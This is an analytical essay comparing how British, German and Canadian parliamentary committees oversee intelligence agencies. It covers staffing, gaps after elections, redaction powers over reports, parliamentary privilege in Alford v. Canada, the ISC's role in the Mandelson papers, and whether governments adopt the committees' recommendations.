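The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) has its own secretariat with a separate budget, so no department it reviews can quietly cut its posts. The secretariat's *2024-25 Departmental Results Report* (2025) gives a staff of 8.4 full-time equivalents and spending of C$3.09 million, or roughly £1.7 million. That is about as many staff as the ISC had, although NSICOP may examine any federal department.

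The secretariat spent almost C$800,000 less than it was authorised to spend. It had planned for ten full-time posts, and vacancies among both staff and members lowered its costs. The secretariat aims to deliver NSICOP's annual report to the Prime Minister by 31 December, but the three reports from 2023 to 2025 were between two and four and a half months late. As in London, filling vacancies seems to be at least as hard as securing funding.

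NSICOP's secretariat is not completely separate from the organisations it examines. It buys administrative, computer and security services from the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, and further computer services from the Communications Security Establishment, the signals intelligence agency. NSICOP has begun a review of the Prime Minister's national security adviser, who works in the Privy Council Office. A small body can hardly build its own top secret network, and the Communications Security Establishment is good at building them. But if NSICOP stores draft criticism on a system run by the organisation under review, it needs firm rules on who can open the files.

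The Control Panel's staff belong to the Bundestag's administration, so the government does not set their pay or decide whether to replace them. The Standing Representative, who leads their investigations, serves for five years and also attends meetings of the G10 Commission and of the panel that approves the services' budgets. The Representative can therefore notice if the three bodies have heard different accounts of the same operation.

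For technical questions, the Control Panel can appoint an outside expert to investigate a specific matter, after consulting the government and with the agreement of two thirds of its members. Members can also nominate assistants from their parliamentary groups, subject to security checks and the panel's consent. These resources are better than anything available to the ISC, but most of them depend on the majority's agreement. The Standing Representative works on the panel's instructions and cannot compensate for members' unwillingness to investigate.

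### Months without a committee

After each dissolution of Parliament, the ISC cannot start work again until the Prime Minister nominates new members. Britain had no committee for more than five months after the 2017 election, for seven months after the December 2019 election and for more than five months after the July 2024 election. Including the election campaigns, the last two gaps together lasted over fourteen months.

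The ISC does not have to wait for elections, as select committees do for their chairs and members. Each House only has to approve a list, as Defty pointed out in 2020. Johnson's illness with Covid-19 and Labour's leadership contest may have contributed to that year's delay in appointing members, but explain only part of it. The delay held up a finished report on Russia. The next gap between committees interrupted security checks on a report about Iran, which the members had completed in November 2023 but could not publish until July 2025.

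Members of Canada's NSICOP also lose their places when Parliament dissolves. The government took about five months to replace them after the September 2019 dissolution and about six months after the one in August 2021. The committee dissolved again in March 2025. Until the government appoints new members, the secretariat remains in place and can prepare material, but the committee has no members to decide what to ask for.

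German law avoids the gap by keeping the old Control Panel at work until the new Bundestag has elected another. In 2025 the Bundestag took three months from its first sitting to elect the new panel, but the old one could legally demand files from the services throughout. The G10 Commission's members also stay on until their successors take over, but for no longer than three months after the old term ends. That limit is risky because the commission must approve interceptions, and a late appointment could leave the services with nobody to ask for approval.

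Under the German rule, people whom the voters have just removed may go on reading secrets for a few months. This seems a minor drawback, because they already know the files, remain bound to secrecy and can start little that their successors could not stop. A British version would have to allow for the fact that Parliament does not exist during an election campaign, but most of each gap has come after the new Parliament met. A legal deadline for the Prime Minister's list would remove that part of the gap without keeping any former MPs in place.

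### Ten years without a meeting

For its first twenty years, the ISC met the Prime Minister annually. At these meetings, members could report on their work and raise complaints with the one person able to overrule the agencies and the Cabinet Office. The meetings stopped after December 2014, and Theresa May, Boris Johnson, Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak all left office without holding one.

No law required the Prime Minister's meetings with the committee, so ending them broke no rule. In January 2024 Lord Coaker, then in opposition, proposed an amendment to a surveillance bill that would have made the government report on the Prime Minister's contact with the committee, but he withdrew it. Dan Jarvis, also in opposition, warned that it was becoming a convention for Prime Ministers not to attend. Both men became ministers that July, and Starmer invited the committee to a meeting on the day in December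 when it elected Beamish as chair.

The Prime Minister met the Intelligence and Security Committee seven months later, on 14 July 2025, and the Committee called the meeting "a very positive reset in the relationship". The next day the High Court lifted the order that had hidden the Afghan data breach, and the members heard of the breach for the first time. It occupied them for the rest of the week. The government could point out that the order was still in force on the 14th, but the Prime Minister had met cleared legislators the day before the disclosure without their being told.

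A regular meeting is still worth having. When May failed to answer the committee's request about witnesses in the rendition inquiry, the members had no occasion to ask her in person. However, Starmer's promises were personal, so Andy Burnham now has to decide whether to keep them. A duty to meet the committee once a year would take an hour or two of a Prime Minister's time and survive a change of government.

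### Whether closeness buys access

Some people defend these ties to the executive as necessary for trust. They argue that intelligence officers will speak more freely to members whom the Prime Minister has approved, and to staff who share their training and habits of discretion. An overseer chosen by political opponents might receive only what the law strictly requires. This argument has some merit. Ministers have agreed to let the ISC examine current operations that it had no right to demand to see. NSICOP received tens of thousands of pages on foreign interference, far more than any government would give an ordinary committee.

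The record in the three countries gives the argument only weak support. NSICOP is the closest of the parliamentary bodies to the executive, yet departments still withheld or redacted about a thousand documents in that same review. The ISC's staff worked inside the Cabinet Office throughout the decade in which Prime Ministers stopped meeting the committee. The Control Panel, whose members and staff do not depend on the government, has the strongest right to original files. But if reports are correct, the German government withheld information from the panel about the origin of Covid-19, so distance from the executive does not guarantee candour either. Three countries are too few to settle the matter, especially as their laws differ in many other ways.

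Officials have good reason to want overseers with security clearances, locked rooms and a record of keeping secrets, but an independent office could provide all of these. It is much less clear why officers would speak more freely to a committee because the Cabinet Office controls its budget or a Prime Minister can dismiss its members. The heads of the British agencies often describe the ISC as part of their "licence to operate", and that licence is more useful to them if the public believes the committee could refuse it.

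Parliament also has to trust the overseer. In 2021 Canada's House of Commons demanded papers about two scientists dismissed from a high-security laboratory in Winnipeg. Trudeau's government sent the papers to NSICOP instead, arguing that its members had the clearance to read them. Opposition MPs objected that NSICOP was not a committee of Parliament and answered to the Prime Minister. The Conservatives withdrew their members from NSICOP in protest and did not return until the following year. The government eventually gave the papers to a temporary committee with one MP from each of the four main parties, and three retired judges decided what the public could see.

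## What overseers may tell parliament and the public

An overseer that finds wrongdoing may be unable to describe it to parliament or the public. In Britain and Canada, the Prime Minister reads each report before Parliament does and can have passages removed. Germany's Control Panel decides for itself whether to speak publicly, but needs a two-thirds majority to do so. If a member disagrees with the result and speaks out alone in parliament, only Canadian law allows them to be prosecuted for it.

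### How a report gets out

Under section 3 of the 2013 Act, the ISC must send every report to the Prime Minister before laying it before Parliament. It must leave out anything that the Prime Minister, after consulting the committee, thinks would prejudice the continuing work of the bodies it oversees. The published version must state whether the committee has left anything out, and the committee can send the omitted material to the Prime Minister separately. Embarrassment is not a ground for removal, but the Prime Minister alone decides what is prejudicial, and the Act sets no deadline for that decision.

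Most of the bargaining over an Intelligence and Security Committee report happens while it is still a draft. The agencies read it, correct errors of fact and ask for deletions. The committee contests the deletions it finds unjustified and marks the others with asterisks. The deletions can be minor. In June 2018 the press alleged that the United States had censored the committee's reports on detention and rendition. Dominic Grieve, then the chair, replied that members had removed one word in more than 300 pages to meet an American concern, according to the committee's *Statements*. He was more annoyed that his own government, which had received the drafts to check for security risks, had used them to brief journalists before publication.

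Section 10 of Germany's Control Panel Act makes the panel's deliberations secret, with an exception for assessments of particular events. If two thirds of the members present agree in advance, the panel may publish its assessment, and any member may then publish a dissent. The panel and any dissenting member must respect the need to protect secrets, but no minister has to approve what they publish. The panel used this procedure for its 2016 findings on the BND's own search terms.

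However, members can publish a dissent only if the majority publishes an assessment; otherwise, they must stay silent. In the panel elected in June 2025, Konstantin von Notz of the Greens could add his own view to a public assessment but needed votes from the governing parties to have one published. The panel's regular reports to the Bundestag are a partial remedy, since the panel must state in them whether the government has met its duty to keep it informed.

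In Canada, the Prime Minister can order revised versions of NSICOP's special reports as well as its annual ones. A revised version must be identified as such and indicate how much was removed and why. NSICOP usually adds a sentence describing the deleted passage, which gives readers much more information than asterisks would. Reports must be tabled within 30 sitting days, which is better than having no limit, although days when Parliament is not sitting do not count.

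| | ISC | Control Panel | NSICOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to leave out | The Prime Minister, after consulting the committee | The panel, by two thirds of the members present | The Prime Minister, after consulting the chair |
| Grounds | Prejudice to the work of the bodies overseen | Protection of secrets | Injury to national security, defence or international relations; legal privilege |
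| Deadline | None | None | 30 sitting days |
| Right to publish a dissent | None in the Act | Yes, if the panel publishes an assessment | None in the Act |
| Immunity for disclosures in parliament | Yes | Yes | No |

### The Russia report

The ISC finished its inquiry into Russian activity against Britain in March 2019. It then spent about seven months agreeing redactions with the intelligence agencies, and sent the report to Boris Johnson for clearance on 17 October. Grieve said that Prime Ministers normally replied within ten working days, but ministers said that clearance often took several weeks. Johnson had not cleared the report when Parliament dissolved on 6 November for a general election.

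Boris Johnson cleared the Intelligence and Security Committee's Russia report for publication on 13 December 2019, the day after he won the general election. By then there was no committee to publish it. The new members published it on 21 July 2020, within days of their first meeting.

Of the sixteen months between the report's completion and its publication, the agencies' redactions and the wait for a new committee each took about seven, and Johnson's clearance took only two. But his two months did the most damage, because they delayed the report until after the election. If he had cleared it within ten working days of 17 October, it would have been ready by 31 October, when Parliament was still sitting.

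Nobody has shown that Johnson held the report back for political reasons. A report on a hostile state's spying needs careful checking, but the agencies had already agreed the text, so there was little left to check. The report's most awkward finding was that the government had not tried to establish whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Johnson had been a leading campaigner for the winning side, and voters might reasonably have wanted to read that finding before choosing a Prime Minister.

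Canada's deadline of 30 sitting days would not have solved the problem, because fewer than 30 remained before the dissolution. Britain would need a shorter deadline, and a rule that a report is cleared unless the Prime Minister has identified particular passages by then.

### Canada's unnamed parliamentarians

NSICOP's report on foreign interference reached Justin Trudeau in March 2024, and a revised version became public on 3 June. It stated, without naming anyone, that some parliamentarians were, in the intelligence services' words, "semi-witting or witting" participants in foreign states' efforts to interfere in Canadian politics. Its examples included accepting money from foreign diplomats or their proxies, and giving a known foreign intelligence officer information received in confidence.

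The committee had good reasons for withholding the names. Publishing them could have exposed sources or harmed a police investigation, and intelligence reports are often wrong. David McGuinty, the committee's chair, also said that the law barred members from disclosing them. But accusing "some" parliamentarians cast suspicion on all of them, including those who had done nothing wrong and could not prove it. The Conservatives demanded the names, and the government refused to release them.

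Party leaders with security clearances could read the full report, but their conflicting reactions made the confusion worse. Elizabeth May of the Greens said she was relieved and had no worries about her current colleagues in the Commons. Jagmeet Singh of the New Democrats was more alarmed after reading it. Neither could quote the passage that had persuaded them. Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, refused to apply for a clearance because he said it would stop him from speaking freely.

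The Commons asked a public inquiry under the judge Marie-Josée Hogue to investigate the allegations. In January 2025 she reported that she had seen no evidence of "traitors" in Parliament, though a few parliamentarians had behaved naively or shown poor judgement in their dealings with foreign officials. She thought the committee had gone further in its report than the intelligence justified, and that some of its findings contained inaccuracies.

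Hogue had advantages over NSICOP, which had worked without many of the relevant Cabinet papers. But the committee could have avoided part of the trouble. It published strong language from intelligence reports without the details that would have let anyone test it. Secrecy rules make this error likely because they remove the details from a report but not the conclusions. A committee that cannot publish its evidence should at least state how strong the evidence is, how many people it concerns and whether they have had a chance to reply.

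### What members may say on their own

If a member of Canada's NSICOP revealed secret information in the Commons, the police could use the speech as evidence against them. Members of the British and German oversight bodies have more legal protection. Section 1(1)(b) of the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence for members of Britain's ISC to disclose intelligence material they received in that role, whether or not the disclosure causes damage. But the Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents courts from questioning what anyone says in Parliament. Article 46 of Germany's Basic Law likewise protects remarks in the Bundestag, except defamatory insults. A British or German member who revealed a secret in the chamber would not risk prison, but could lose their reputation and their seat on the oversight body.

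Secrecy also limits members' ordinary political freedom. In July 2023 Theresa Villiers withdrew from the ISC's inquiry into Iran because she often spoke publicly about the country and worried that taking part would restrict what she could say. Members who have read classified files must remember in every interview which facts they learned from those files rather than from the newspapers.

The whole Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) faced a similar problem that month. Sir John Saunders, the judge who led the inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, had suggested that the ISC monitor his secret recommendations. The committee declined, saying that the limits on its public reporting would prevent it from being open about the work and so frustrate the people who cared about it. It preferred the Investigatory Powers Commissioner or a recalled inquiry to do the monitoring. The members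 evidently thought that bereaved families would get little from a committee that could not tell them whether anything had changed.

### Alford v. Canada

Section 11 of the NSICOP Act forbids members to disclose information that they obtained or had access to through their work on the committee and that a government department is taking measures to protect. Under section 12, current and former members prosecuted for such a disclosure cannot claim immunity based on parliamentary privilege, even if they made it in a speech to their own House. Canadian secrecy law allows a sentence of up to 14 years in the gravest cases.

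Ryan Alford, a law professor at Lakehead University in Ontario, challenged section 12 because he feared it would stop parliamentarians from exposing government abuses. A judge first dismissed his case for lack of standing, but in 2019 the Court of Appeal for Ontario granted him public interest standing. He then won in the Superior Court, where Justice Fregeau held that free speech in Parliament was so basic to Canadian democracy that limiting it in this way required a constitutional amendment. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision in April 2024.

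According to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary of *Alford v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), the court heard the case in November 2025 and dismissed Alford's appeal on 1 May 2026 by eight votes to one.

Justice Malcolm Rowe, writing for the majority, began with section 18 of the Constitution Act, 1867, which lets Parliament define its own privileges by legislation. He read "define" as including the power to reduce them. A law that does so is an ordinary use of a power the constitution already grants, so it needs no amendment. As BLG's *Loose lips sink ships*, a law firm's account of the judgment, explains, he found only three constraints on the power:

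- Parliament may not give itself greater privileges than the British House of Commons holds when the law passes.
- It may not undermine its own basic function as a legislature, for example by abolishing privilege altogether.
- It must respect other constitutional rules on how Parliament works, such as the right to debate in English or French.

Rowe concluded that section 12 stayed within those limits because its effect was narrow. It restricts only what parliamentarians who choose to join NSICOP may say about protected information they receive there. Parliament had decided to give the courts a little of its jurisdiction in return for better oversight of national security.

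Justice Suzanne Côté accepted Rowe's reading of section 18 but not his conclusion. In her view, sections 11 and 12 together let the executive set the boundaries of lawful speech in Parliament and let the courts punish members who cross them, while Parliament has no part in either. She called the restriction unprecedented, and found it broad and indeterminate because the Act does not limit the protected information to any particular kind or subject.

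The majority is persuasive on the legal question, because Parliament passed section 12, can repeal it, and forces nobody to join the committee. Côté's objection is stronger as criticism of the policy. The second condition in section 11 depends on what a department does with its own papers, so a department that had broken the law could bring the evidence under the ban by protecting it. NSICOP must report activity it thinks unlawful to the responsible minister and the attorney general, but both belong to the government. A narrower section could keep the criminal penalty for revealing sources, methods and current operations, and let members tell their House that the government had acted illegally.

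Other laws may now copy section 12. Nichini, a lawyer at Dentons, expects in *The Supreme Court of Canada defines the scope of parliamentary privilege* (2026) that other circumstances could justify a similar loss of privilege, and notes that the judgment leaves unclear which protections Parliament could never remove.

### How the ISC got the last word on the Mandelson papers

Britain has recently tried letting the overseer make the final decision on publication. Keir Starmer dismissed Lord Mandelson as ambassador to Washington in September 2025 over his friendship with Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender. On 4 February 2026, the Conservatives proposed a motion demanding the papers on Mandelson's appointment, and the government proposed an exception for "papers prejudicial to UK national security or international relations". The government would then have decided which papers were prejudicial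 while its own conduct was under investigation.

MPs from both main parties objected, according to Westminster Brief's record of the debate. One former Conservative minister said the exception could not be there "to spare the Labour party's blushes". Angela Rayner, Starmer's former deputy, wanted a role for the ISC. Sir Jeremy Wright, the ISC's deputy chair, pointed out that the committee existed to see material the whole House could not. Nick Thomas-Symonds, for the government, first offered an independent barrister and ISC scrutiny of the process. After the Speaker indicated he might accept a late handwritten amendment, the government added wording that the excepted papers "shall instead be referred" to the ISC. The House agreed without a vote.

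This arrangement had no close precedent. Labour's 2022 motion on the peerage of Evgeny Lebedev had allowed redactions for national security but gave no one outside government the power to reject them. Prospect's *The prime minister has lost the trust of the Commons* (2026) ranked the new arrangement among the most important events of Britain's recent constitutional history, which may overstate its importance, since it covered only one set of papers.

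The amendment did not specify what the ISC could do with the papers it received. A minister told the House that the committee would decide, but the government and the committee were still discussing the point three weeks later. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee (2026), officials confirmed in writing on 26 February that neither the Prime Minister nor anyone else in government could overrule a decision to publish.

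The government handled the earlier stages itself. It agreed with the police which papers might prejudice their investigation into Mandelson, decided which documents the motion covered, and picked out those it thought harmful to publish. It sent only this last group to the committee, which refused to advise on the rest, as it explained in a notice of 10 February (Intelligence and Security Committee (2026)).

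### What the committee decided and what it complained of

The Intelligence and Security Committee (2026) reported that its members first met on 5 March to consider one document with one proposed redaction, which they upheld. Hundreds more documents followed. Members read each document individually in secure rooms and then met to rule on the redactions, more than once for five hours. If they rejected a redaction, the government could contest the decision, and the committee would meet again and settle it.

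Lord Beamish told the Lords on 28 April that the review was complete, in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson Humble Address* (2026). He asked for a hearing on contested redactions, which shows that members had rejected some of the proposed redactions. He also complained that the Foreign Office, then under Sir Olly Robbins, had at first refused to give Mandelson's vetting document even to the Cabinet Office. By 15 May the committee had made final decisions on 337 documents, according to Nation.Cymru's *Redactions to Mandelson documents ‘too broad’, says intelligence watchdog*.

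By then the dispute was about passages the government was removing for other reasons. It blacked out junior officials' names, contact details, other people's personal data and legally privileged advice. Wright told the Commons on 19 May that the government also planned to withhold material for commercial confidentiality and to protect the monarch, according to Westminster Brief's *Lord Mandelson* (2026). The committee replied that the motion allowed no such exceptions and that the government was applying them far too broadly. Darren Jones, the minister in charge, said earlier governments had done the same when answering similar motions.

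Jones had a good case for redacting telephone numbers and the names of junior staff, because the public has no need to identify them. The case for redacting commercially confidential material is weaker, because Mandelson's business interests were one of the subjects of the motion. Nobody outside government could check those redactions, so the ISC's final say over national security redactions did not stop officials from withholding a passage on other grounds.

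The vetting file caused the sharpest disagreement. The government showed the committee a summary and recommendation but withheld the underlying interviews, arguing that people would stop answering vetting questions honestly if their answers might be disclosed. Jones (2026) told the House in *Closing Statement on the Humble Address* that Beamish agreed with that reasoning. But Beamish had also said that the file fell within the motion, so the government had to persuade Parliament to exempt it. Another committee member rejected the government's reasoning altogether in the debate of 3 June, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026).

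The papers also alarmed members about how the government worked. Beamish criticised ministers' and officials' use of WhatsApp and insecure computer systems, missing records of decisions in the Foreign Office, and the overriding of security concerns raised by the agencies (Westminster Brief).

The government published a first batch of papers in March and about 1,500 pages on 1 June, when it said it had complied in full apart from papers held for the police. The police later cleared some of these, and the government published a third volume, listing 32 items, on 26 November (Cabinet Office, *Return to an Address of the Honourable the House of Commons*, 2026). It cannot publish the remaining papers until doing so would no longer prejudice the investigation or any trial.

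### Whether only ministers can judge the harm

British and Canadian law both treat the head of government as the right person to decide whether publication would harm security. Ministers see more intelligence than any committee, know how an ally is likely to react, and have to deal with any damage. A legislator may not realise that a seemingly harmless sentence, combined with what a foreign service already knows, would identify a source.

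But officials can pass on most of that knowledge. They could explain to the ISC why a passage was dangerous, and try again if the members were not convinced. The members did not behave recklessly. They upheld the first redaction they saw, and their chair accepted that the vetting interviews should stay secret. No passage they released is publicly known to have caused harm. Canada had already taken such decisions away from ministers for the Winnipeg laboratory papers.

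The Mandelson case was a fairly easy test, because the papers concerned a diplomatic appointment and few are likely to have described agents or current operations. Any damage to a source or an alliance might also stay secret for years. The work took a great deal of time for nine part-time members, whose office was already short of staff. The case shows that ministers are not the only people who can make such judgements, but it does not prove that a committee would do as well with the file of a failed operation.

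It has also left British law inconsistent. In May 2026 the ISC could order the release of a passage in the government's own papers over the Prime Minister's objection, but if the committee put the same information in its own report, the Prime Minister could remove it, with no deadline for deciding. Parliament could fix this by amending section 3 so that the Prime Minister proposes deletions by a set date and the committee rules on them. A senior judge could perhaps decide disputes about sources and current operations.

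## Whether governments change course after oversight

A government can let a critical report appear and then ignore it. The G10 Commission can stop an interception, but the ISC, the Control Panel and NSICOP can only recommend changes. Whether those changes happen depends on ministers, or on a parliament willing to press them.

Oversight can deter wrongdoing, because officials expect somebody to examine what they do. It can find wrongdoing that has already happened. It can also change conduct, by getting a government to amend a law, rewrite a rule or drop a practice. An overseer may do well at one of these and badly at another. For example, the ISC's rendition inquiry found a great deal, but years too late to help the detainees.

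Deterrence is probably the most valuable of the three, but outsiders can hardly observe it. If an officer never proposes an operation because an overseer might read the file, the decision leaves no public record. Undetected wrongdoing leaves none either, so a year without reported abuses may mean that the agencies behaved well or that the overseer missed their wrongdoing. In 2008, a reader of the ISC's first reports on detainees and rendition could not have known how much was still to be disclosed.

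The overseers' own accounts also call for some caution, because a body that wants more money or power has a reason to stress obstruction, just as ministers have a reason to stress cooperation. In its latest annual report, the ISC both complains of obstruction and asks for more staff. NSICOP wants amendments to its Act. Their complaints may well be true, and the ISC's staffing figures support this.

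Changes in conduct are easier to study because governments put some of them in writing.

### NSICOP's lists of recommendations

NSICOP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) makes Canada's record look almost perfect, because it lists only two outstanding recommendations from earlier reviews, and the government has now answered both. These are the two that had no answer in NSICOP's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), which listed 29 recommendations from eight reviews. Of the other 27, the government had answered 26 and events had overtaken one.

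The lists may have prompted some of these answers. In the 2023 list, NSICOP's *Annex B*, the government gave only a partial update on the review of how it sets intelligence priorities. A year later, it responded to all four of the review's recommendations.

But the government can answer a recommendation without accepting it, as these examples from the two annual reports show:

| NSICOP's recommendation | The government's answer | Result |
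|---|---|---|
| Written ministerial direction on the border agency's sensitive intelligence work | The minister issued one in February 2022 | Carried out |
| A framework for responding to terrorist hostage-takings | Eight departments and agencies helped to develop one, and more than 160 officials received training | Largely carried out |
| Withdrawal of a military directive on collecting information about Canadians | The department issued a revised directive | Partly carried out |
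| A law to govern defence intelligence | The department studied its legal authority and will keep updating its policies | No law reported |
| Common measures of progress on diversity across the intelligence agencies | Departments will keep their separate plans | Declined |

Canada's NSICOP raised the need for a defence intelligence law in two reviews. The government gave the same two-sentence reply to both, and both count as answered.

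The 2025 list of outstanding recommendations is also incomplete. NSICOP made six recommendations in its 2024 report on foreign interference, and the government formally responded to two. The other four are missing from the list. In one of them, NSICOP called for new legislation, and Parliament passed much of it in June 2024 as Bill C-70, which created a registry of foreign influence and new criminal offences. In another, NSICOP asked the intelligence agencies to agree on when foreign interference is serious enough to act on. NSICOP does not explain why it left that one out.

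Some government responses took years. In 2018, after reviewing Justin Trudeau's visit to India, the committee recommended briefing MPs and senators on foreign interference as soon as they were sworn in, and regularly afterwards. Leaks of secret intelligence later caused a political crisis, and in March 2023 Trudeau admitted that his government needed to follow up the committee's recommendations better. The intelligence service and other agencies briefed all the party caucuses in the Commons in 2024. The leaks probably did more than the recommendation to bring about the briefings, but the recommendation made it hard for the government to claim that nobody had warned it.

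The quickest response came on lawful access, the power of police and intelligence officers to obtain private communications with legal authority. The committee sent its report, which it described as unanimous, to the Prime Minister in March 2025 (NSICOP, 2025). The government introduced a bill on the subject in June, three months before the report became public. The government agreed with five of the seven recommendations and partly agreed with the other two.

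Most of those recommendations, however, would give the police and the intelligence service things they wanted, such as easier access to subscriber information and a duty on communications companies to make their systems interceptable. In the recommendation most likely to restrain them, NSICOP asked for policies on how agencies buy, use and report on spyware, which investigators install on a suspect's phone or computer. The government partly disagreed, citing existing court authorisation and internal controls, but promised to look for gaps. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that an overseer is influential, or that it mostly recommends what the government already wants to do.

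Even a simple count of completed recommendations can be wrong. New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) publishes a scorecard for the domestic intelligence service. It first showed that the service had completed 11 of 21 recommendations, or 52 per cent. IGIS's *Amendment to the 2024/25 Annual Report* raised the figure to 18, or 86 per cent, after IGIS and the service compared their records. Canada would still do well to copy the scorecard, because it separates completed recommendations from refused ones.

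### What the ISC has changed

The ISC's annual report has no such list, but it gives the dates of government responses. The government responded to the committee's July 2023 report on China after nine weeks and to its December 2023 report on international partnerships after eleven weeks. In December 2024 the committee also received an update on the unpublished recommendations in the partnerships report.

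Prompt answers did not always satisfy the members. Julian Lewis, then the chair, welcomed the government's response on China as a "substantial attempt", but said it was misleading to imply that the committee's findings were out of date. He said the committee had kept up with events until two months before publication, which was easy "given the glacial pace" of the government's China policy.

The best-known success of the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee began with its 2015 report on privacy and security, which followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by American and British agencies. The report recommended a new Act to set out the British agencies' intrusive powers, the purposes for which they could use them and the authorisation they needed. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 did this, and the committee says its report was part of the reason.

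The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) was only partly responsible for the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Two other expert reviews also called for a new law in 2015, and an existing surveillance law was due to expire at the end of 2016. The Act's main new safeguard, which requires a judge to approve a minister's warrant, owed more to those reviews than to the ISC, which had wanted to leave the decision with ministers.

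The committee's influence on later bills is easier to trace, because anyone can compare the text before and after it objected. The National Security Bill of 2022 would have exempted the intelligence services and armed forces from the offence of encouraging or assisting crimes abroad when their work required it. The committee proposed replacing the exemption with a narrower defence that officers would have to raise case by case, and the government accepted.

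The committee also won changes to the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024. The agencies need approval from a Secretary of State, a judge and the Prime Minister to intercept an MP's communications. The bill would have let any Secretary of State stand in for a Prime Minister who was "unavailable". After the committee objected, the government changed this to "unable" and limited the stand-ins to five Secretaries of State who know how warrants work. Ministers had also wanted to give public bodies back the power to demand metadata about people's calls and messages, but could not tell the committee which bodies. The final Act names them, and ministers must make regulations to add others.

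The government refused a smaller request. The bill required an annual report to ministers on the agencies' use of datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy, and the committee asked that it and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner receive copies. Ministers instead created a second, less detailed report for the committee alone. This added to the agencies' work and gave the overseers less information than the committee had requested.

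The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee has succeeded in getting bills changed because the government needs Parliament's votes to pass them. It has had less success when ministers could do nothing, as they did for years about its outdated Memorandum of Understanding. It has repeatedly called for reform of the Official Secrets Act 1989. A Home Secretary told MPs in 2022 that the government would return to the subject at "the right moment", but a year later her successor told the committee that there were no plans to do so.

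Some evidence suggests that the agencies have changed too. After the 2018 rendition reports, the government asked the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to review its guidance for officers dealing with prisoners held abroad, and it adopted new principles in 2019. In its 2023 report on international partnerships, the committee found "a significant improvement in processes and procedures" for working with foreign services. This is encouraging, but much of the evidence came from the agencies themselves, and better procedures do not guarantee that officers will act properly.

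### Germany after the Control Panel's findings

In October 2016, three months after the Control Panel criticised the BND's own search terms, the Bundestag passed rules on foreign surveillance that limited the BND's use of search terms aimed at EU institutions, the public authorities of member states and EU citizens. The panel deserves only part of the credit, because the governing parties had introduced their bill in the same month that the panel published its findings, and journalists and the Bundestag's inquiry into the NSA were already pressing for change.

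The new rules did much less for people outside the European Union, who had to wait for the Constitutional Court's 2020 ruling. *Towards democratic intelligence oversight* (Kniep, Ewert and colleagues, 2023) examthe lawsuit behind that ruling, whistleblowing in the United States and a British campaign against the 2016 Act. The researchers used archives, legal documents and interviews with people who had fought over surveillance laws. They found that much of the history of oversight has been driven by scandals that whistleblowers, activists and journalists exposed, and that governments often responded by creating official bodies.

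This fits the German record well. However, the researchers deliberately chose disputes in which outsiders were active, so they were likely to find that outsiders mattered. A change that the Control Panel obtained privately would not have shown up in their study.

Defty, Bochel and Kirkpatrick (2014), in *Watching the watchers*, studied how committees and individual members of the British Parliament scrutinise the intelligence agencies. Drawing on that research, Bochel and Defty (2017), in *Parliamentary Oversight of Intelligence Agencies*, concluded that the members' expertise matters as well as their legal powers, and found little interest among other MPs. The Commons began to hold annual debates on the work of the Intelligence and Security Committee in 1998, but on average only 19 members spoke, many of them current or former members of the committee. When Bochel and Defty wrote, the last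 substantive debate had been in 2011. Ministers can therefore ignore a recommendation with little consequence, because few MPs will ask them about it.

### Patrols and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress oversees government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems by reading documents, holding hearings and visiting agencies, which is thorough but expensive. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that help citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and complain, so legislators need to act only when someone does. A legislature that seems idle may therefore be relying on complaints, and officials who expect complaints may behave better.

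Secrecy undermines oversight that relies on complaints from the people affected. Unlike a farmer who loses a subsidy, somebody whose phone the BND has tapped will not notice and complain. Warnings about secret action therefore tend to come from journalists and from insiders, who may go to prison for giving them.

Germany's G10 Commission comes closest to routine oversight that does not wait for a scandal, because every interception order must go before it. But it mostly examines what the intelligence services present in their applications. The Parliamentary Control Panel has the legal powers to investigate on its own initiative and a Standing Representative to do much of the work, but its best-known investigation followed revelations about the NSA.

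The ISC routinely monitors the agencies' money and staffing, on which it receives quarterly reports. Its inquiries, by its own description, tend to concentrate on "current events and issues of concern", so they depend more on problems coming to its attention. It has done little routine monitoring on site in recent years.

NSICOP does more routine oversight than the ISC does. It has reviewed the border agency, the foreign ministry and the federal police, and each year it automatically receives reports from twelve organisations on the risk that sharing information with foreign states will lead to mistreatment. However, its reviews of the India visit and of foreign interference followed news reports. The committee is also slow, completing one review in 2024 despite meeting 40 times.

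Overseers need both routine inspections and outside disclosures. Inspectors who had the right papers missed that MI5's account of Agent X was false, and the BBC had to expose the falsehood. But legislators can do little with a disclosure if they don't know which files to ask for, and they learn that mainly from routine work.

### Whether weak oversight is worse than none

Some critics think that a weak overseer does more harm than good. People who hear that a security-cleared committee is watching the secret services may stop worrying about them. If the committee sees little and cannot compel anyone to act, the services gain public trust they have not earned. Bigo, Mc Cluskey and Tréguer, who edited a collection of essays on the subject, argue that oversight and the legitimisation of secret state violence reinforce each other. Kniep and colleagues similarly warn that governments can use overseers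 to build support for wider powers. On this view, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 should have ended bulk surveillance but instead made it respectable.

A weak committee can also take the place of other scrutiny. In 1985, the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee was investigating the sinking of the Argentine warship *General Belgrano* during the Falklands War. Its members read secret intelligence under supervision at the Foreign Office, though they could not take notes. When the same committee later asked to see intelligence on the decision to invade Iraq, the government refused because the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) now existed to do this work. Bochel and Defty record similar refusals to MPs examining the Omagh bombing and to a committee investigating the interrogation of terrorist suspects.

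This is a serious drawback, but the earlier arrangement was hardly better. Select committees saw intelligence only when ministers chose to share it. For much of the agencies' history, governments would not admit that the agencies existed, and MPs could not ask about them.

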